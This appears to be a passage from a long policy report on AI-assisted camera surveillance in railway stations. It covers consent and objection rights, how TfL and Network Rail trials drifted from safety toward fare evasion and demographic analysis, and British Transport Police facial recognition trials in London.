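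Consent could work for a service that people sign up for, such as one that alerts staff when a blind passenger arrives and needs help. But to find that passenger, the software would also have to analyse everyone else on the platform, and they would not have signed up.

CNIL neither favours nor excludes any legal basis in principle, but in practice operators rely on a public task or a legitimate interest, neither of which requires passengers to agree. The operator must still tell people what it is doing and, unless a law provides otherwise, consider their objections.

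### Signs that few people noticed

In a guide for local authorities, CNIL (2024) requires permanent, visible signs wherever a town films people, with more details elsewhere, such as on its website. For augmented cameras, CNIL also expects operators to explain what the software does, partly because it works without any contact with the people it analyses.

The operators in the French Olympic trial followed this model. SNCF put up 150 posters at station entrances and exits and on platforms, and the Paris police put up 40. RATP installed permanent posters, while Cannes used solid panels like motorway signs. CNIL helped with the wording. The posters listed the events the software was meant to detect and had a code people could scan to open a web page about the trial and their rights.

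During the Olympics, SNCF received no requests for information or for access to footage, and only 32 people viewed its web page. The Comité d'évaluation suggested that people either didn't see the posters or saw them and weren't concerned. Its own visits support the first explanation, since the posters, especially the A4 ones, were often so small that even people who knew about the trial missed them. The committee also thought that the phrase "augmented video protection" and its logo explained little.

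The committee did not object to the operators leaving the cameras' exact positions off the posters, because people might damage or avoid the cameras. This is reasonable for security, but even a careful reader of the posters could not tell which part of a station to avoid.

People who asked for their footage had to give the date, time and place, and perhaps describe their clothes or send a photograph, so that an employee could search the recordings by hand and blur everyone else. They therefore had to tell the operator who they were to find out what supposedly anonymous software had recorded about them. SNCF received 11 requests over the whole trial and granted three, which meant anonymising 24 video sequences. It refused the others because the station was not in the trial or because staff could not find the person. RATP received three requests, all from people whom the software had not flagged.

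At Willesden Green, TfL also relied on signs and a web page, according to its impact assessment. London has a public register for such assessments, and the mayor's office told the bodies it oversees to publish theirs as projects go live, according to Computer Weekly's *Mayor launches London Privacy Register for smart city information*. The register's entry for the trial, Transport for London's *Smart Stations*, was last updated on 29 February 2024, five months after the trial ended, though the assessment may have been published earlier. Even prompt publication would mostly help journalists and campaigners, since few passengers check a register before travelling.

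### What the French public thought

The lack of complaints could still mean that most people approve. To find out, the Comité d'évaluation commissioned the polling company Verian to survey 1,005 people, a representative sample of the French population, online in December 2024. Verian also ran three focus groups in Paris and Marseille.

| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support video surveillance in public places to fight crime | 90% |
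| Support AI that spots risky situations without recognising anyone | 81% |
| Support AI that recognises a person or their physical traits | 76% |
| Think AI will make general surveillance commonplace | 62% |
| Think it may be misused | 59% |
| Think it could lead to discrimination | 54% |
| Had heard of the Olympic trial | 61% |
| Said they knew exactly what the trial was | about 20% |

This is strong evidence that the French public does not reject the software. Many respondents supported it even though they expected it to cause problems. But respondents overall did not consider it a priority. When asked what would do most for public safety, 38% chose more police on the streets and 18% chose cameras with AI.

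Support fell by only five points when the software could recognise people. Operators base much of their case on not identifying anyone, but most respondents didn't seem to mind either way. Some may have understood the difference and accepted both, though others probably did not see it. Students from Sciences Po, a Paris university, interviewed 40 SNCF passengers during the first tests and found that the passengers struggled to tell the software from facial recognition. The focus groups also often associated the trial with facial recognition.

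Most people in the focus groups readily accepted surveillance in public places as long as "one has nothing to reproach oneself for". A commuter can easily meet that condition, but it is harder for someone who sleeps in a station and sets off alerts by lying down. An online survey probably reached very few people in that position. Even if it had reached more of them, it would have measured only approval, and the 81% who approve cannot consent for the rest.

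### Objecting to the analysis

The GDPR gives people a right to object when an organisation justifies using their data by a public task or a legitimate interest. They must give reasons that relate to their own situation. The organisation must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh those reasons, so on paper the burden of proof is on the operator.

In its impact assessment for Willesden Green, TfL judged that any objection was unlikely to succeed. CNIL reaches a similar conclusion about most augmented cameras, either because they film everyone who passes and cannot exclude a person who has objected, or because an objection would defeat the purpose of the system. A trespass alarm, for example, would fail if trespassers could opt out of it.

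Respecting objections could also require the software to identify people. To leave one passenger out of the analysis, it would first have to recognise her, perhaps by comparing every face in the station with a list of people who had objected. French rules on statistics therefore allow an operator to exclude objections if the possible ways of objecting would intrude more than the analysis itself.

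CNIL requires a legal text for most uses, and that text must justify removing the right to object and add safeguards. The decree for the Olympic trial removed this right. CNIL now accepts that a public authority can adopt such a text itself within its own areas of responsibility, though not for policing. This is practical, but it may let the authority that wants the cameras also decide that nobody can object to them.

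An operator can also respond to an objection by changing the system instead of excluding the person who objected. Suppose a wheelchair user complains that the wheelchair alert at her station notifies staff of her presence every morning, although she has never needed help. The operator cannot easily make the software ignore her alone, but it could switch that alert off or limit it to journeys towards stations without lifts. Either change would resolve her objection without anybody having to recognise her. An operator that expects every objection to fail is less likely to look for such a solution.

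People can also go to court, but only if they know what the authorities have decided. The Paris police prefect signed the order covering the start of the Olympics on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony, and published it five days later. The Comité d'évaluation acknowledged that the delay had made it harder to challenge the order in court.

### São Paulo: consent for advertising

A Brazilian court required consent in a case about advertising. In 2018 ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed "interactive doors" with advertising screens and cameras at seven stations, and a consumer group sued. According to the company, the system counted people, measured how long they paid attention, and estimated their gender, age group and emotions.

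ViaQuatro argued that the software detected faces but stored no images and produced only statistics. The 37th Civil Court of São Paulo (2021) found that the company had not proved this and had never asked for an expert to examine the equipment in the stations. The judge added that even if the company was right, it had used passengers' images for profit without their knowledge. She considered face detection close enough to biometric data to need specific consent under Brazil's data protection law, and noted that the passengers included children.

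Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022) summarises the ruling as requiring consent for any facial recognition or detection software, but the order covers only the equipment on Line 4. The judge said that collecting images for passengers' safety "would not only be acceptable, but necessary". The case is therefore a poor precedent against an alarm that detects people on the tracks, though a good one against an operator that wants to use the same cameras to sell advertising.

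The court said ViaQuatro could resume if it gave clear information and obtained consent beforehand, but did not explain how. If one person agreed by pressing a button on the screen, the camera would still film the people behind them. In the meantime, ViaQuatro was free to show advertisements on the screens with the cameras covered, which suggests it could run this part of its business without analysing faces.

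The consumer group Idec asked for R$100 million in damages, and the judge awarded R$100,000. Idec (2023) reported that an appeal court raised the award to R$500,000 in May 2023 and that the company could still appeal.

### Osaka: a safety purpose that did not persuade people

An experiment in Japan drew protests even though it was meant to improve safety. In November 2013 NICT, a public research institute, announced in *大規模複合施設における ICT 技術の利用実証実験を大阪ステーションシティで実施* (2013) that it would study how people moved through Osaka's main station, to see whether the information could help with evacuations in a disaster. It planned to start in April 2014, using 92 cameras.

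*調査報告書* (菊池, 石井 and colleagues, 2014), the report of NICT's review committee, describes a design with substantial privacy protections. The software would delete each image within ten seconds. It would follow people between cameras by their faces, clothes or walk, but delete this data when they left or overnight. The railway company would receive only statistics, with small numbers hidden.

Campaigners still demanded that NICT cancel the experiment. They called its purpose vague and said that a long experiment without consent seriously violated human rights, according to *これまでの経緯*, NICT's timeline of the dispute. Members of the public asked for a clear explanation and wanted to know whether the data might be used for other purposes.

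On 11 March 2014, NICT postponed the experiment until it had resolved these concerns (*大阪ステーションシティでのＩＣＴ技術の利用実証実験の延期について*, 2014). The next day, Osaka's city council called on the national government to have the privacy issues examined carefully.

The review committee considered it especially important that railway passengers had to walk through the station complex and could not realistically refuse the filming. It compared them with the "captive audience" in a 1988 case before Japan's Supreme Court, in which a passenger objected to advertising announcements on Osaka's subway. The passenger lost, but one judge, Masami Itō, wrote that although people must generally accept less privacy in public places, this could be different for passengers who have to take the train and therefore have to listen. The same reasoning suggests that a station needs stricter rules than a park, where people can more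 easily choose another path.

菊池 and colleagues found that the filming itself would violate people's rights over their own image at most trivially. They still recommended giving people a way to avoid the cameras and letting them see at a glance whether the cameras were running. A marked route without cameras would help an unwilling passenger more than a legal right to object, as long as the route wasn't much longer.

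NICT had also planned a preliminary stage in which everyone would give written consent. Its updated plan, *実験の実施内容に関するアップデート*, describes recruited participants walking past the cameras at night where there were no ordinary passengers, with five or six people in the first round and about 50 in later ones. The station averaged more than 800,000 passengers a day. If asking each of them for consent took ten seconds, staff would need over 2,200 hours a day.

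### Can anyone agree on passengers' behalf?

The Osaka protesters needed to act together to achieve what they did. Since individual consent is impractical, perhaps passengers could consent or object as a group.

Passengers could consent or object through elected representatives. A parliament or city council can debate the software in public, set limits on it and later change its mind. But a vote does not amount to consent from each person. In the São Paulo case, the public prosecutor argued that the metro authority's approval was irrelevant because the state cannot give away citizens' fundamental rights, and the judge adopted that opinion. The argument goes too far if applied to all legislation, since legislatures may restrict many rights for good reasons, but it does explain why the operator must still show, even after a vote, that the analysis is necessary and proportionate. Many passengers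 also have no vote where they travel, including most of the foreign visitors who came to Paris for the Olympics.

Operators could also consult passengers directly. The GDPR requires organisations writing an impact assessment to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, where appropriate. According to its impact assessment, TfL consulted staff and unions. This was sensible because staff appear on the cameras and have to respond to the alerts, but they cannot speak for passengers. The Comité d'évaluation suggested that French operators hold a public meeting every year if the software stayed in use. Passengers would have more influence if operators also asked them beforehand which alerts they wanted. However, consultation is not binding, so operators can go ahead even if passengers object.

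### What consent to rescue would cover

A third approach is to ask what passengers would consent to if they could. Someone lying unconscious on the tracks cannot consent, but almost anyone in that position would want staff to see them and stop the train.

This is a persuasive reason to help a person in danger, but a weaker reason to analyse everyone else every day in case they need help. Many people would probably accept that too, as they accept paying for insurance, if the intrusion were small. An alarm triggered only when someone enters the track area is a very small intrusion, while a system like the one in Montreal, which gives every passenger a suicide risk score, is a much larger one.

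Suicide, which causes most deaths on Europe's railways, is also a problem for the argument. The Montreal recordings suggest that many people at risk are undecided, but some would refuse rescue at that moment. A railway that stops a train for somebody who wants to die is protecting them, and it would be more honest to justify this by the value of their life than by consent they might not have given.

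Operators can easily stretch imagined consent to cover more uses. One could say, for example, that passengers would agree to searches for fare evaders because everybody else pays for the lost revenue. ViaQuatro argued similarly that advertising income helped keep fares moderate. The prosecutor replied that all the profit went to the company. Even if passengers had benefited, they might have preferred to pay slightly more and keep their facial expressions private. Operators should interpret imagined consent narrowly, because passengers cannot withdraw consent they never gave.

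On a narrow reading, consent to rescue covers what the rescue requires, but not checking whether the person had a ticket. Staff may look at the picture, stop the train and give the ambulance crew a description. They may also need to keep the recording for a while to find out whether the alarm worked.

The Osaka committee disagreed about a harder case, in which the operator wants to reuse only the statistics. In minutes published by NICT, one member, Takagi, argued that if disaster safety made it lawful to collect the data, anything NICT passed on had to serve that purpose too. Another member, Kobayashi, did not think people had a right to control information once nobody could connect it with them. Kobayashi's view is reasonable for a count of people using a staircase, but it does not apply to a picture of a recognisable person on the tracks.

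## How London station trials moved beyond safety

In under a year at Willesden Green, TfL went from counting fare evaders to saving pictures of their faces. Network Rail's trials had helped persuade TfL to try the software. Those trials also covered more than safety, but their other uses were planned from early on.

### What TfL planned

The Willesden Green trial began as a safety project. In February 2021 the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 presented the idea to a Transport for London (TfL) group responsible for reducing passenger injuries. According to TfL's end-of-trial review, O2 had already supplied video surveillance software to Network Rail, and TfL staff liked the results from Waterloo, Dawlish and Marsden. They looked for a station with many passengers and few staff.

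The team listed 77 possible uses, rated 33 of them high or medium priority, and settled on 11 groups after talking to station staff and specialists. The 11 groups contained 30 triggers. Twenty-one would send supervisors a live alert, for example about a person on the track, somebody loitering, a wheelchair, a smoker or a dog without a lead. The other nine would only produce statistics, counting people entering and leaving, prams, heavy luggage and five kinds of fare evasion, such as crawling under a gate or following another passenger through it.

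Fare evasion was therefore on the list from the start. What TfL changed was how it used the alerts.

TfL also adopted seven design principles. Two mainly protected passengers by committing TfL to blur all faces and not to use facial recognition. Three protected staff by committing TfL not to use the software to discipline them, measure their performance or replace them. TfL had consulted the trade unions early and agreed with them that supervisors could choose whether to use the system.

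TfL kept the pictures for 14 days, the same as its ordinary camera footage. To study trends, it planned to keep a written record of each alert for four years, listing the type of behaviour, date, time and camera. Once the pictures and footage were deleted, these records would normally contain little to show who had been there.

### What the alerts produced

The software raised over 44,000 alerts in the year, including some from TfL's own tests. Over 19,000 reached supervisors in real time, about 55 a day.

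| Group | Alerts | Sent to supervisors live? | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 | No | Over 300 on some days |
| Unauthorised access | Just over 7,000 | Yes | Many were train drivers at work |
| Safeguarding | Over 4,500 | Yes | 2,194 for standing over the yellow line and 1,953 for sitting on a bench |
| Crime and anti-social behaviour | 720 | Yes | 644 for bicycles and e-scooters, 6 for weapons |
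| Stranded passengers | 127 | Yes | People stuck at the gates or stairs |
| Unattended items | 76 | Yes | Staff investigated some of them |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | Yes | The station has no lift |

Nearly three in five alerts were about fares. TfL's totals don't quite match, since it reported 25,000 alerts collected only for statistics, fewer than it counted for fare evasion alone.

In response to the safety alerts, supervisors made over 300 extra announcements asking passengers to stand back, about one for every seven yellow-line alerts. They also sent staff to help when people entered the track or closed areas. But they acknowledged only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which TfL had designed partly around how people behave before suicide attempts. Some supervisors answered alerts hours or days late, so TfL made the system close any alert left unanswered for an hour.

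TfL reported that supervisors had marked only 1% of alerts as invalid, which is probably too low. One per cent of 19,000 alerts is 190, and the bicycle and e-scooter alerts alone could account for that many errors if a third of them were wrong. TfL switched those alerts off because the software confused e-scooters with children's scooters and produced "high numbers of false alerts".

Mistaken fare evasion alerts for children who followed a parent through the gate rose sharply at school travel times. TfL's height rule would not have prevented such an alert for a tall twelve-year-old. These mistakes only inflated a count while TfL was just collecting statistics, but after it stopped blurring the pictures, they could leave an innocent family's faces in a file of suspected offenders.

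### From counting fare evaders to pursuing them

TfL introduced the fare evasion alerts last and agreed with the unions not to show them to station staff, who might face violence if they confronted someone. The team then watched hours of recordings, noted the evasions the software had missed and used them to retrain it. The software raised 3,341 fare evasion alerts in May 2023 and 3,802 in June. TfL had wanted its revenue control team to check each alert, but there were too many. It thought the alerts were accurate enough to let the system acknowledge them automatically.

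Towards the end of the first six months, the project team proposed either extending the trial at Willesden Green or moving to other stations with high fare evasion. The trial's steering group and a TfL group on revenue protection both supported the extension. The extension's main aim was to find out whether the software could help TfL catch persistent evaders.

| | First phase | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
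| Purpose of fare evasion alerts | Statistics | Identifying, stopping and prosecuting persistent evaders |
| Faces in these pictures | Blurred | Visible |
| How long TfL kept the pictures | 14 days | Longer for repeat evaders, under the new requirements |
| Connecting incidents | Not part of the plan | Inspectors could link incidents involving the same person |
| Facial recognition | None | None |

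In an appendix to the review, Transport for London drew the new process as a comic strip. A station assistant sees someone evade a fare and reports it in a staff app. An inspector finds the matching alert and sends the picture to the assistant, who confirms that it shows the right person. The inspector then links other alerts that show the same person and checks for a pattern. In the example, the person passes through on weekdays between 7:00 and 7:30, so inspectors wait at the station at that time, stop the person and interview them under caution.

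The software never compares faces in this process, so TfL kept its promise about facial recognition. But the process still records when a particular person uses the station. In terms of the four levels of analysis, TfL had moved from detecting events to identifying people, with its staff doing the identifying.

TfL was also discussing with the British Transport Police whether to share pictures of prolific evaders. The police would try to identify them and find their addresses so that TfL could bring a private prosecution. TfL wrote that this would need a separate agreement if it went ahead.

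The plan did not work in the time available. Station assistants supported the idea but filed only a handful of reports, too few for TfL to build a case against any repeat offender. The gates also sometimes stood open because staff were short. TfL had removed the anonymity of suspected evaders without catching any persistent ones, though a longer trial might have had better results.

### Was this function creep?

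TfL has a reasonable defence. It had already informed passengers, through its ordinary station signs, that it used cameras for safety, security and detecting crime, and fare evasion can be a crime. Prosecutions would have relied on statements from staff, not on the software. TfL's impact assessment form includes a definition of function creep and an instruction to update the assessment when a purpose changes, which staff followed.

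TfL's privacy team approved the updated assessment in August 2023, about six weeks before the trial ended. The team considered the risks to individuals low because of "Blurring of images and human decision-making", although, according to the same document, TfL would not blur fare evasion pictures. The document's list of uses still described fare evasion tracking as for analysis only. TfL had updated the project description without properly reconsidering the risk.

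Koops's definition requires the change to be imperceptible, but managers inside TfL knew what they were changing. Passengers had much less chance to notice, and TfL acknowledged in the assessment that passengers might not expect the Underground to analyse its camera footage in this way. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* (2024) drew on a Wired article about the public records, which appeared months after the trial had finished. Passengers therefore could not have debated Phase 2 while it was happening, and "function creep" fairly describes the change from their perspective.

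It is less clear whether TfL avoided a new decision of equal weight, because internal groups approved both the original trial and Phase 2. The second decision arguably had as much weight as the first, but neither had very much. In Big Brother Watch's *London Underground uses AI to monitor commuters’ behaviour in a new trail* (2024), Madeleine Stone calls for greater transparency and public consultation on such monitoring at transport hubs, which would have been useful before both phases.

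### Network Rail's trials

Network Rail's trials became public in May 2024, when *Here's how Network Rail is using that crazy AI camera tech* (O'Malley, 2024) listed eight large stations and two small ones, based on documents obtained under freedom of information law. Big Brother Watch published its own findings the following month. According to TechSpot, one spreadsheet contained 50 possible uses, although Network Rail did not necessarily test them all.

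Several of the uses were for safety. At Reading, the software detected seven people climbing over a wall by Platform 1 between 23 January and 13 April 2023, one of whom first threw a bicycle over onto a public footpath. Fare evaders also used this wall to leave the station. Network Rail used the evidence to justify an anti-climb barrier, and Cisco reported no more incidents after it was completed. This was a good use of the software because it led to a permanent barrier that involves no surveillance.

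The work with the police on bicycle theft at Reading also seems to have worked. Cisco reported that thefts fell by 72% from the year before and that courts convicted 13 people. But Network Rail had installed new cameras as well as software, and Cisco gave no figures for a comparable station, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. Cisco called the result a "secondary crime benefit" discovered during the project. Many cyclists would welcome it, but it is also a clear example of a system gaining a new use because somebody noticed it could do more.

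The demographic function had much less to do with safety. One camera at each station, usually by the ticket gates, photographed people as they crossed an invisible line. The system sent the images to Amazon's Rekognition software, which estimated each person's sex and age range and, according to Cisco, could also return an emotion such as happy, sad or angry. Cisco suggested that the emotion data might measure customer satisfaction and that Network Rail could use the demographic data to increase advertising and retail revenue.

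Nobody showed that it would. Network Rail's property division never became fully involved, and there was no way to check the accuracy of the estimates. Managers at Manchester Piccadilly still listed the function among those to continue, as useful for customer service. The software for detecting people at risk of suicide never ran because it depended on one camera at Euston, which failed early on. Network Rail did not replace the camera because wireless coverage was poor and there was little perceived need for it at a station where all trains terminate.

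Network Rail had another source of demographic information. In December 2022 it commissioned BT to estimate passengers' journeys and demographics from mobile phone signals, according to its *Mobile Network Data* (2025). Phone data raises its own privacy questions and cannot show who is standing in front of a particular advertisement, but it makes it harder to argue that Network Rail needed to analyse faces to learn who travels by train.

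#### The dispute about emotions

Network Rail's denial that it analysed emotions is hard to reconcile with comments by the head of Purple Transform, which supplied the analytics. Security Today reports that he told Wired the project had discontinued emotion recognition during the tests and that the system stored no images while the function was active.

Both statements could be partly true if Amazon's software returned emotion scores that Network Rail never looked at or used. Even then, the software would have examined passengers' faces for signs of emotion, so Network Rail needs to explain its denial more fully.

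The demographic part of the programme has ended, as Railnews (2024) and The Press and Journal reported. Big Brother Watch complained about the emotion recognition to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. The regulator does not appear to have published a decision.

Network Rail records passengers to keep property and premises safe and secure and to prevent and detect crime, according to its *Surveillance privacy notice*. Estimating their ages to sell advertising does not fit those purposes. The trial included this demographic function from the start, whereas the change at Willesden Green was gradual. Network Rail had bundled a commercial use with a safety system, which could mislead passengers just as much as adding it later.

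### Why the uses spread

Station surveillance expands beyond safety partly because an operator that has installed cameras and software has an incentive to find more uses for them. Managers at Manchester Piccadilly did not want to continue counting people or monitoring queues, so Cisco recommended redeploying the cameras. One suggested use was detecting people crossing the tracks between two platforms, although the managers knew of only about one such incident a year. In London, TfL's impact assessment called for any new camera to be usable "for other purposes in future where required".

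An earlier TfL trial had less potential for function creep. O'Malley's *Test tube* describes how, in late 2019, TfL pointed a camera down at the ticket gates at Blackhorse Road to measure queues and change the direction of a gate when necessary. A later analysis estimated that automating all the gates could let up to 30% more passengers through. The live trial lasted less than two weeks and TfL did not extend the system, perhaps because of the pandemic. One trial proves little, but a camera that captures only the tops of people's heads is clearly harder to reuse for identifying them.

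It is easier to make a financial case for detecting fare evasion than for preventing accidents, because an operator can more easily put a price on a missed fare than on an accident that did not happen. If every fare evasion alert at Willesden Green in June 2023 had represented a lost fare of £3, TfL would have lost about £11,400 there that month. Lydall's *AI trials on Tube to tackle the £130m scourge of fare dodging* indicates the cost across the whole network. TfL also faces political pressure to recover this money. A witness told the London Assembly's transport committee in July 2025 that "the jury is out" on whether TfL's strategy would reduce fare evasion, according to a letter from the London Assembly (2025).

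Safety functions can have financial uses too. Manchester Piccadilly's managers wanted alerts for falls so the station would keep the footage in case of compensation claims. They said passengers could claim for up to two years, but the station deleted footage of unnoticed falls after 30 days. The footage might help an injured passenger prove their case or help the railway defend itself.

Cisco proposed charging a licence fee for each camera. The basic licence would cover most uses, including trespass detection and people counting, so an operator that had paid for a track alarm could add other basic functions to that camera at little extra cost. Demographic analysis would need a more expensive licence, and Cisco expected customers to use it sparingly, so price can also limit expansion.

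TfL's attempt to detect aggression shows how easily a detection rule can change. The team did not have enough training data to recognise aggressive acts, so it set the software to detect raised arms instead. This gave staff a silent way to call for help if they couldn't reach their radios, but anyone who raised their arms for another reason could also set off an aggression alert.

Rules are also easy to remove. TfL switched off the alerts for litter, bicycles and one of the platform gates after staff complained about them or found them unhelpful. Fare evasion produced far more alerts, but station staff never saw them and so had little reason to object. A function that creates no work for staff can grow for months before anyone asks whether it should continue.

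The lack of outside approval made this easier. TfL's steering group included managers, engineers, privacy advisers and a revenue inspector, but nobody who represented passengers. Under TfL's form, staff had to consult the Information Commissioner if they accepted a high remaining risk, but the privacy team had rated the risk low. The unions were the main independent voice. TfL's documents don't show that it weakened its promises to staff in Phase 2, but its promise to blur passengers' faces lasted about six months for suspected fare evaders. Passengers had no comparable bargaining power, and TfL expected any individual objection to fail.

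### What TfL and Network Rail have done since

After the trial, TfL said it wanted to take the fare evasion technology further, and Time Out reported that TfL planned to introduce it at more stations. Siwan Hayward, TfL's director of security, policing and enforcement, had chaired the revenue protection group that supported Phase 2. Hayward said the pilot had improved TfL's data on fare evasion and that the technology was not a facial recognition tool.

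TfL was more cautious in its statement to O'Malley. It said it was considering the design of a second phase but had not decided to add stations or functions, and that any wider introduction would depend on "a full consultation with local communities" and others. If TfL keeps that promise, passengers will have a say they did not have at Willesden Green.

TfL's known projects since then, at Custom House and on the Piccadilly line, have been narrower, focusing on the tracks and the platform edge. In January 2025 ActonW3 reported that TfL was looking for other sites for trials like the Custom House one later that year. These projects are good evidence that an operator can return to a limited safety purpose after a broader experiment, although TfL has not ruled out using the software against fare evaders again.

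Network Rail's *Rail Industry Visual Safety & Security Systems Strategy* (2026), published in April, sets out plans for a larger, more connected system. The plan is to improve existing cameras by 2027, connect the separate systems in 2028 and 2029, and add more new technology between 2030 and 2034. The British Transport Police and authorised staff in control rooms anywhere in the country would be able to see live video. The expected savings are up to £20 million a year in payments for train delays and about £16 million a year related to safety.

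The practical case for connecting the cameras is strong. At many locations, staff still have to copy footage onto a hard drive or USB stick, which is a poor way to respond to an emergency. But a connected network also makes it easier to apply a new use everywhere at once. The strategy covers safety and crime, but also studying passenger flow and how long people stay in one place. In January 2026, Network Rail separately asked suppliers for ways to understand passenger movements across the network and on all trains, without specifying cameras (*Pre market engagement-Understanding Rail Demand*, 2026).

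Network Rail explains in *Rail industry’s video technology strategy will help create a safer, smarter railway* that it drew up the strategy with the police, train operators and other industry partners. Network Rail and its partners acknowledge the privacy risks and promise to protect recordings from misuse. They also want every camera to have a defined purpose, which could help prevent function creep.

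But the purposes they name are wide-area detection, observation and close-range identification, which describe how much detail a camera can capture but not why anyone needs it. A camera for "close-range identification" could help staff find a missing child or a fare evader. It could also supply faces for the kind of police matching that began at London Bridge in February 2026, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. Network Rail expects equipment to stay in place for 7 to 15 years, so a camera installed in 2030 with such a loosely defined purpose could still be put to new uses in 2045.

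## Facial recognition in stations: expansion or a separate decision?

Opponents of automated video surveillance often expect it to end in facial recognition. Some expect the same software to start recognising faces, as BriefCam did after an update while French police were using it. Others expect passengers who are used to one kind of analysis to be less likely to resist the next. In 2026 the British Transport Police, which polices Britain's railways, began a trial of scanning faces at London stations. The trial gives little support to the prediction about software, but the prediction about passengers is harder to dismiss.

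### The police brought their own cameras

British Transport Police announced a six-month trial of live facial recognition, which began at London Bridge on 11 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026). In August the force added Underground stations, starting with Victoria on the 11th, and extended the trial to November. The cameras would rotate between Underground and Network Rail stations, according to British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* (2026).

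The police announced these deployments, which did not reuse event-detection software. British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) describes a highly visible mobile camera column, distinct from the fixed cameras that passengers expect on the railway. Under the assessment, officers should consider less intrusive alternatives to facial recognition before each deployment, including "non-biometric analytics", which is software that doesn't identify anyone.

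Facial recognition also has different camera requirements. It typically needs 20 to 100 pixels between a person's eyes, so an ordinary two-megapixel camera can cover only three or four people walking side by side. A camera placed to show a whole platform would often capture too little detail for facial recognition.

The software raises an alert when a face in the marked zone scores above 0.64 for similarity to one on the watchlist. An operator then compares the two pictures, and an officer near the cameras checks again before deciding whether to speak to the person.

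TfL supported bringing live facial recognition to the Underground as a way to tackle violence against women and girls. Transport for London (2026) cites research in which 400 of 1,006 respondents had avoided a journey on public transport because they felt unsafe. Women and girls had also suggested using live facial recognition. The purpose is serious, but a watchlist can only find offenders whom the police have already identified. Siwan Hayward, a senior figure at TfL, supports both the trial and the pursuit of fare evaders at Willesden Green, but the two share no camera or program.

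### Who goes on the watchlist

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) requires a new watchlist for each deployment. Staff compile it no more than 24 hours beforehand, the head of intelligence or a deputy approves it, and the police delete it within 24 hours of the deployment ending. A list typically has several hundred to a few thousand entries.

Most people eligible for listing are wanted by the courts or for questioning about serious offences or crimes with a victim. A lower category of offence counts only if it involves domestic violence or violence against women and girls. The police may also list people on bail or under court orders, for example if their presence at the station would break a condition.

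The police do not need specific intelligence that somebody will pass through the station. A home address nearby, an earlier offence there or the general tendency of railway offenders to travel can be enough. For routine deployments, the policy also covers people suspected of any "recordable" offence, meaning one that goes on police records, if the offence is among the force's priority crime types. The force has said publicly that it does not intend to look for minor offenders, but the policy gives it more room than that.

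In one of the policy's examples, which is closer to protest, a technology exhibition faces credible threats of violence from people who object to its data practices. The watchlist would include those who had made explicit threats or tried to force their way into similar events. Stopping violence is a legitimate purpose, but a police force that lists people in connection with a political dispute needs to be very strict about who counts as a threat.

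Several of the limits are provisional. British Transport Police left missing people off the lists at first but said it would consider adding them. In its answers to common questions, the force said the lists would cover only people of interest to it during the trial, and that including people wanted by other forces would depend on national policy. It had also intended to use only custody photographs, but after consultation and before the launch, it added an exception for security camera images when there is an imminent threat of serious harm.

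Each of these additions would be easy to defend on its own. Few people would object to finding a missing child, for example. But each would widen the list through a revised police document, without a vote in parliament.

### One false alert from half a million faces

In 18 deployments between February and July, police scanned more than 500,000 faces and received one false alert, according to Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*. Equipment hire and staffing cost £320,786, or about £17,800 per deployment. None of the arrests came directly from the technology, Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The results had been much the same in June, when police had scanned over 330,000 faces, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London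 stations* (2026).

This is a very good result for protecting people against wrongful stops, since the police's own guideline of at most one false alert per 1,000 people would have allowed 500 false alerts. But by the end of July, the trial had failed completely as a way of finding offenders.

The police's explanation, reported in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026), was that they had deliberately set a high threshold and that railways were an unusually difficult environment. They said officers at the deployments had made 13 arrests without help from the software, for offences including theft, and that crime had fallen during the operations, which they attributed to the wider police activity. This is a fair account of what officers achieved, but it supports putting officers in stations rather than scanning faces there.

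Officers also identified and arrested four people wanted by other forces. The watchlists covered only people of interest to the transport police, so the software probably could not have flagged these four. The police therefore have a practical reason to widen the lists after the trial.

A street trial in south London had a very different result. The Metropolitan Police mounted cameras in Croydon town centre from October 2025 to March 2026 and credited them with 170 arrests, according to IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* (2026). Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert. At the same rate, the station trial would have led to about 180 arrests.

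One likely reason is that over 60% of the people arrested in Croydon had offended there, so a local watchlist suited the area, whereas station crowds come from many places. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, said that the location, time of day and make-up of the watchlist all have to be right, according to a Rossiyskaya Gazeta summary (2026) of a Guardian report.

Even so, a result of zero is surprising. If each watchlist had 500 people on it, and they used these stations as often as London's other nine million or so residents, about 28 of them should have appeared among 500,000 faces. Wanted people may avoid stations, or at least a conspicuous camera column with police officers around it, or the software may have missed them as they walked past.

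The police can check for missed faces by putting volunteers from their own staff on a test watchlist, having them walk past the cameras and counting how many the software recognises. If it recognised 45 out of 50, missed faces would be an unlikely explanation for the result. Under the policy, the force should record and report this rate, but it did not include the rate in the figures it promised to publish after each deployment. As with the French event-detection trial, the public has learned much more about false alerts than about missed detections.

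### Wanted people found, other faces deleted

The police case for facial recognition also rests on its use outside stations. The Metropolitan Police scanned about four million faces in 2025 and made 801 arrests as a result, or about one for every 5,000 faces, according to figures given in court and reported by City AM. Those arrested in Croydon included a man wanted for rape and a woman wanted for more than 20 years, whom a patrolling officer would probably not have recognised.

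Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026), however, gives only 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. In Croydon alone, the total rose from about 100 in January to 170 by the end of March, so the two counts probably use different definitions. In Wilding's *The rise of facial recognition policing* (2026), theft was the most common offence among arrests that forces had announced or disclosed.

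The other main reply is that the software deletes the facial data of everyone who does not match. The Metropolitan Police's lawyer told the High Court that this happens within a fraction of a second, and called the intrusion "only minimal". This is a strong answer to the fear that the police are building a database of passengers' faces, but not to the objection that they check everybody to find a few, because the check comes before the deletion.

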